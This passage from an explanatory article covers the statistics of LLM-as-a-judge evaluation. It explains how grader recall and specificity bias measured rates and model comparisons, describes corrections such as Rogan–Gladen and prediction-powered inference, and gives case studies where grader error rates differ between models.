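The measured rate is correct when the true rate is 7.7% for A and 55% for B. It is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when the true rate is above it. The point is 75% for the main example grader in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It was about 18% for the legal grader, which is why that grader accepted 62.1% of answers when people accepted 72.0%.

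On the labelled items, the measured rate differs from the human rate by (FP − FN)/N, while accuracy is 1 − (FP + FN)/N. An accuracy of 93% therefore guarantees only that the two rates are within 7 percentage points of each other on those items.

### Differences between models

Often the question is which of two models misbehaves more. Subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

measured gap = (recall + specificity − 1) × true gap = J × true gap.

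If one chatbot writes harmful replies 10% of the time and another 30%, the true gap is 20 points. With Model A as the grader (J = 0.567), the measured gap is 11.3 points, and with Model B (J = 0.778) it is 15.6. Collot and colleagues conclude from this formula that a higher J gives a stronger signal, and their simulation with random graders supports this conclusion.

Unlike MCC, the conclusion doesn't account for sampling noise. If each chatbot writes n replies and the grader's measured rate is around y, the standard error of the gap is about √(2y(1 − y)/n). The ratio of a small gap to this noise is proportional to J/√(y(1 − y)), which the last two columns show. A higher number means a better chance of detecting a small difference.

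| True rate | A reports | B reports | Detection, A | Detection, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 13.0% | 2.93 | 2.31 |
| 10% | 9.0% | 20.0% | 1.98 | 1.94 |
| 30% | 20.3% | 35.6% | 1.41 | 1.62 |
| 50% | 31.7% | 51.1% | 1.22 | 1.56 |

When the behaviour occurs in 10% of replies, the two graders need to grade nearly the same number of replies to detect a given difference. At 30%, A needs about a third more than B, and at 1%, B needs 60% more than A. The grader with the higher J is therefore a good choice for common behaviours but can be a bad one for rare behaviours.

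At a true rate of 10%, a perfect grader would have a detection score of 3.33. The number of replies needed is inversely proportional to the square of the detection score, so 2,000 replies graded by Model A provide about as much information as 700 labelled by people. Dividing a grader's detection score by the perfect grader's score gives its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), and the square of the MCC is the effective sample size as a fraction of the number of graded replies. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives a corresponding rule for two AI agents that attempt the same tasks, using the correlation between the judged differences and the true ones.

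Grading more replies is an easy way to reduce this noise, but it doesn't change the bias in the measured rate.

### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for the true rate removes the bias. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the result in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

When Model A reports 9%, the corrected rate is (0.09 + 0.967 − 1)/0.567 = 10%. When it reports 20.3%, the corrected rate is 30%.

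Accuracy cannot replace recall and specificity in this formula. Suppose a grader is 93% accurate on the 1,000 labelled replies and reports a rate of 9% for a new chatbot. The corrected rate is 1.3% if all 70 of its errors on those replies were false alarms, and 30% if they were all misses. Readers can make the correction if a paper also gives the prevalence and the grader's yes-rate.

The correction becomes less reliable when the behaviour is rare. Dobi and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of views break a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. About half of its flags are then wrong, and the measured rate is nearly double the true one. Missed violations matter much less, because a recall of 90% can lower the rate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore words its prompt to keep false alarms low. It publishes the uncorrected rate until the false-alarm rate reaches about a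 tenth of the measured rate, or the gap between the model and people becomes large enough to be mistaken for a real trend.

That limit is hard to check. If the measured rate is 0.2%, a tenth of it is 0.02%. To be 95% sure that the grader's false alarm rate is below 0.02%, people would have to confirm that about 15,000 posts are harmless and find that the grader had flagged none of them.

If the measured rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers into similar and not similar. In an earlier test on 164 pairs, it had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others, so any measured rate below 3.2% became zero. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, however, the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be from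 1% to 9%. A measured rate of 5% corrects to 2.2% with the observed error rates, to about 4.5% if the false-alarm rate is 1%, and to zero if it is 9%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their confidence intervals by redrawing both error rates at random.

The correction fails completely for a grader that never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The chatbot's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate flagged a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the quality scores that a language model was giving the same conversations. With a recall of 0% and a specificity of 100%, J is zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

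### The cost in human labels

Researchers estimate recall and specificity from a limited number of human labels, so the corrected rate is uncertain even if the grader has judged millions of replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives its variance as

[y(1 − y)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/n₀ + t² × recall × (1 − recall)/n₁] / J²

where y is the measured rate, t is the corrected rate, n is the number of graded replies, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of replies that people labelled "no" and "yes". More grading shrinks only the first term. The 95% interval is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side, with small adjustments for limited samples. In the paper's simulations, with 1,000 graded items and 200 labels, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

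The paper also estimates that about 200 labels are needed for an interval less than 10 points wide when recall is 90%, specificity is 70% and the measured rate is 30%. With those numbers and an even split between the two classes, its published code gives an interval of 13 points at 200 labels and needs about 360 labels to get below 10. The example is also favourable because the measured rate equals the false-alarm rate, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval has no lower half. A measured rate of 50%, which corrects to 33%, would need nearly 900 labels for the same width.

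Without the grader, about 340 human labels on a random sample of the test replies would give an equally narrow interval at 33%. According to the paper, a corrected grader with equal recall and specificity needs both to be above about 85% to do better than this. At 90%, the grader helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders the researchers tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences.

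Model A does not meet the condition either. With the 1,000 labelled replies from the invented example, its corrected rate of 10% has a margin of error of ±2.5 points, no matter how many more replies it grades. The 1,000 human labels alone give a margin of ±1.9 points.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the correction with another method, prediction-powered inference. In its tuned form, it starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them:

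estimate = human rate on labelled items + λ × (grader's rate on all other items − grader's rate on labelled items)

The weight λ depends on how closely the grader's judgements follow people's. For Model A, λ would be about 0.62, and the margin would fall to 1.5 points. Chen and colleagues prove that even the untuned version, with λ set to 1, has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

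Their proof assumes that the labelled items are a random part of the data that researchers want to measure. Suppose the labels come from last month, when 10% of replies were harmful, and the true rate is now 30%. Model A reports 20.3%, up from 9%. The tuned method gives 10% + 0.62 × 11.3 points, or 17%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* prefers the older correction because it needs only recall and specificity to stay the same, whereas the tuned method also needs the same mix of cases. When fresh labels come from the data being measured, prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

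### Graders whose errors depend on the model

Both the shrinking formula and the reuse of old labels assume that the grader makes errors at the same rates on every model's replies, which Collot and colleagues list among the limits of their argument. In an invented example, two chatbots both write harmful replies 10% of the time, but Model A catches 60% of the first chatbot's and only 50% of the second's, which are subtler. It reports harmful rates of 9% and 8%. Correcting both with the first chatbot's error rates gives 10% and 8.2%, which widens the false gap from 1 point to 1.8. This happens because dividing by J enlarges any gap caused by the grader's uneven errors along with any real difference.

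A correction that uses the same error rates for every model cannot change their order, because it shifts and stretches every measured rate in the same way. But in tests on Chatbot Arena, correcting each model's win rate did change the order. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the corrected rates ranked six models exactly as people's votes did in 37 of 100 trials, while the uncorrected rates never did. With GPT-4.1, the correction reduced the number of matching trials from 86 to 46, because a tenth of the data was too little to estimate the error rates well. When the researchers used 40% of the data to estimate them, the correction raised the number from 61 to 75.

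*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly shared error rates can fail. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two graders read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and judged whether it led to the correct answer. Scored against the answer key, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

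| Method | Grader: Mistral Large | Grader: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

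Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, so its uncorrected scores put Qwen 12.7 points ahead when Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points ahead. Dividing the gap by Mistral's J for Qwen, 0.38, widened Qwen's apparent lead to about 33 points. This increased the error from 17.5 points to 37.8, and the confidence interval was far from the true gap. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the intervals were too wide to be useful because Mistral's J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead by about 9 points.

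Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the two estimates clearly differ. In biology they did, with both graders. In mathematics they did not, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals for the gap excluded zero. Gemma 3 was actually 0.3 points ahead. The check can therefore reveal that error rates differ, but when two models are close, a shared correction can mislead even if the check finds no clear difference.

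The biology example covered one subject and used two weak graders, but Li found the same problem with newer graders and many more models. Li used 35 public submissions of a simple coding agent, most of which ran different language models. Each had tried to fix 250 software faults, and the software's own tests decided whether a fix worked. Three graders judged the same fixes without seeing the test results. GPT-5 mini accepted between 9.5% and 90% of the failed fixes, depending on the agent. All three graders accepted a larger share of the failed fixes from stronger agents, apparently because those fixes look more like working ones.

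Li then compared 20 pairs of successive versions, such as a model and its replacement. The uncorrected gap between versions was off by 3.8 points on average, and half of the true gaps were under five points. Correcting the new version's rate with the grader's error rates on the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points. On a second set of tasks, in which agents used websites, reusing the grader's error rates on another agent raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. When Li simulated graders with the same error rates for every agent, reusing those rates did not raise the average error on the website tasks, so noise in the estimated error rates does not explain the increase.

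The graders also made upgrades look more certain than they were. In 8 of 60 comparisons, the graders' verdicts showed a clear improvement but the tests were inconclusive, although the tests leaned towards improvement in six of the eight. When one model switched to a high-effort setting, its success rate fell by 0.4 points according to the tests but rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points according to two graders. The tests can be wrong too, so some of these disagreements may not be graders' errors.

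Li recommends labelling a sample of both versions' current output. With human labels for 80 tasks, adding the graders' verdicts narrowed the interval for the gap between versions by only 5% on the coding tasks and 13% on the web tasks. Human labels therefore provide most of the precision in a close comparison between two versions.
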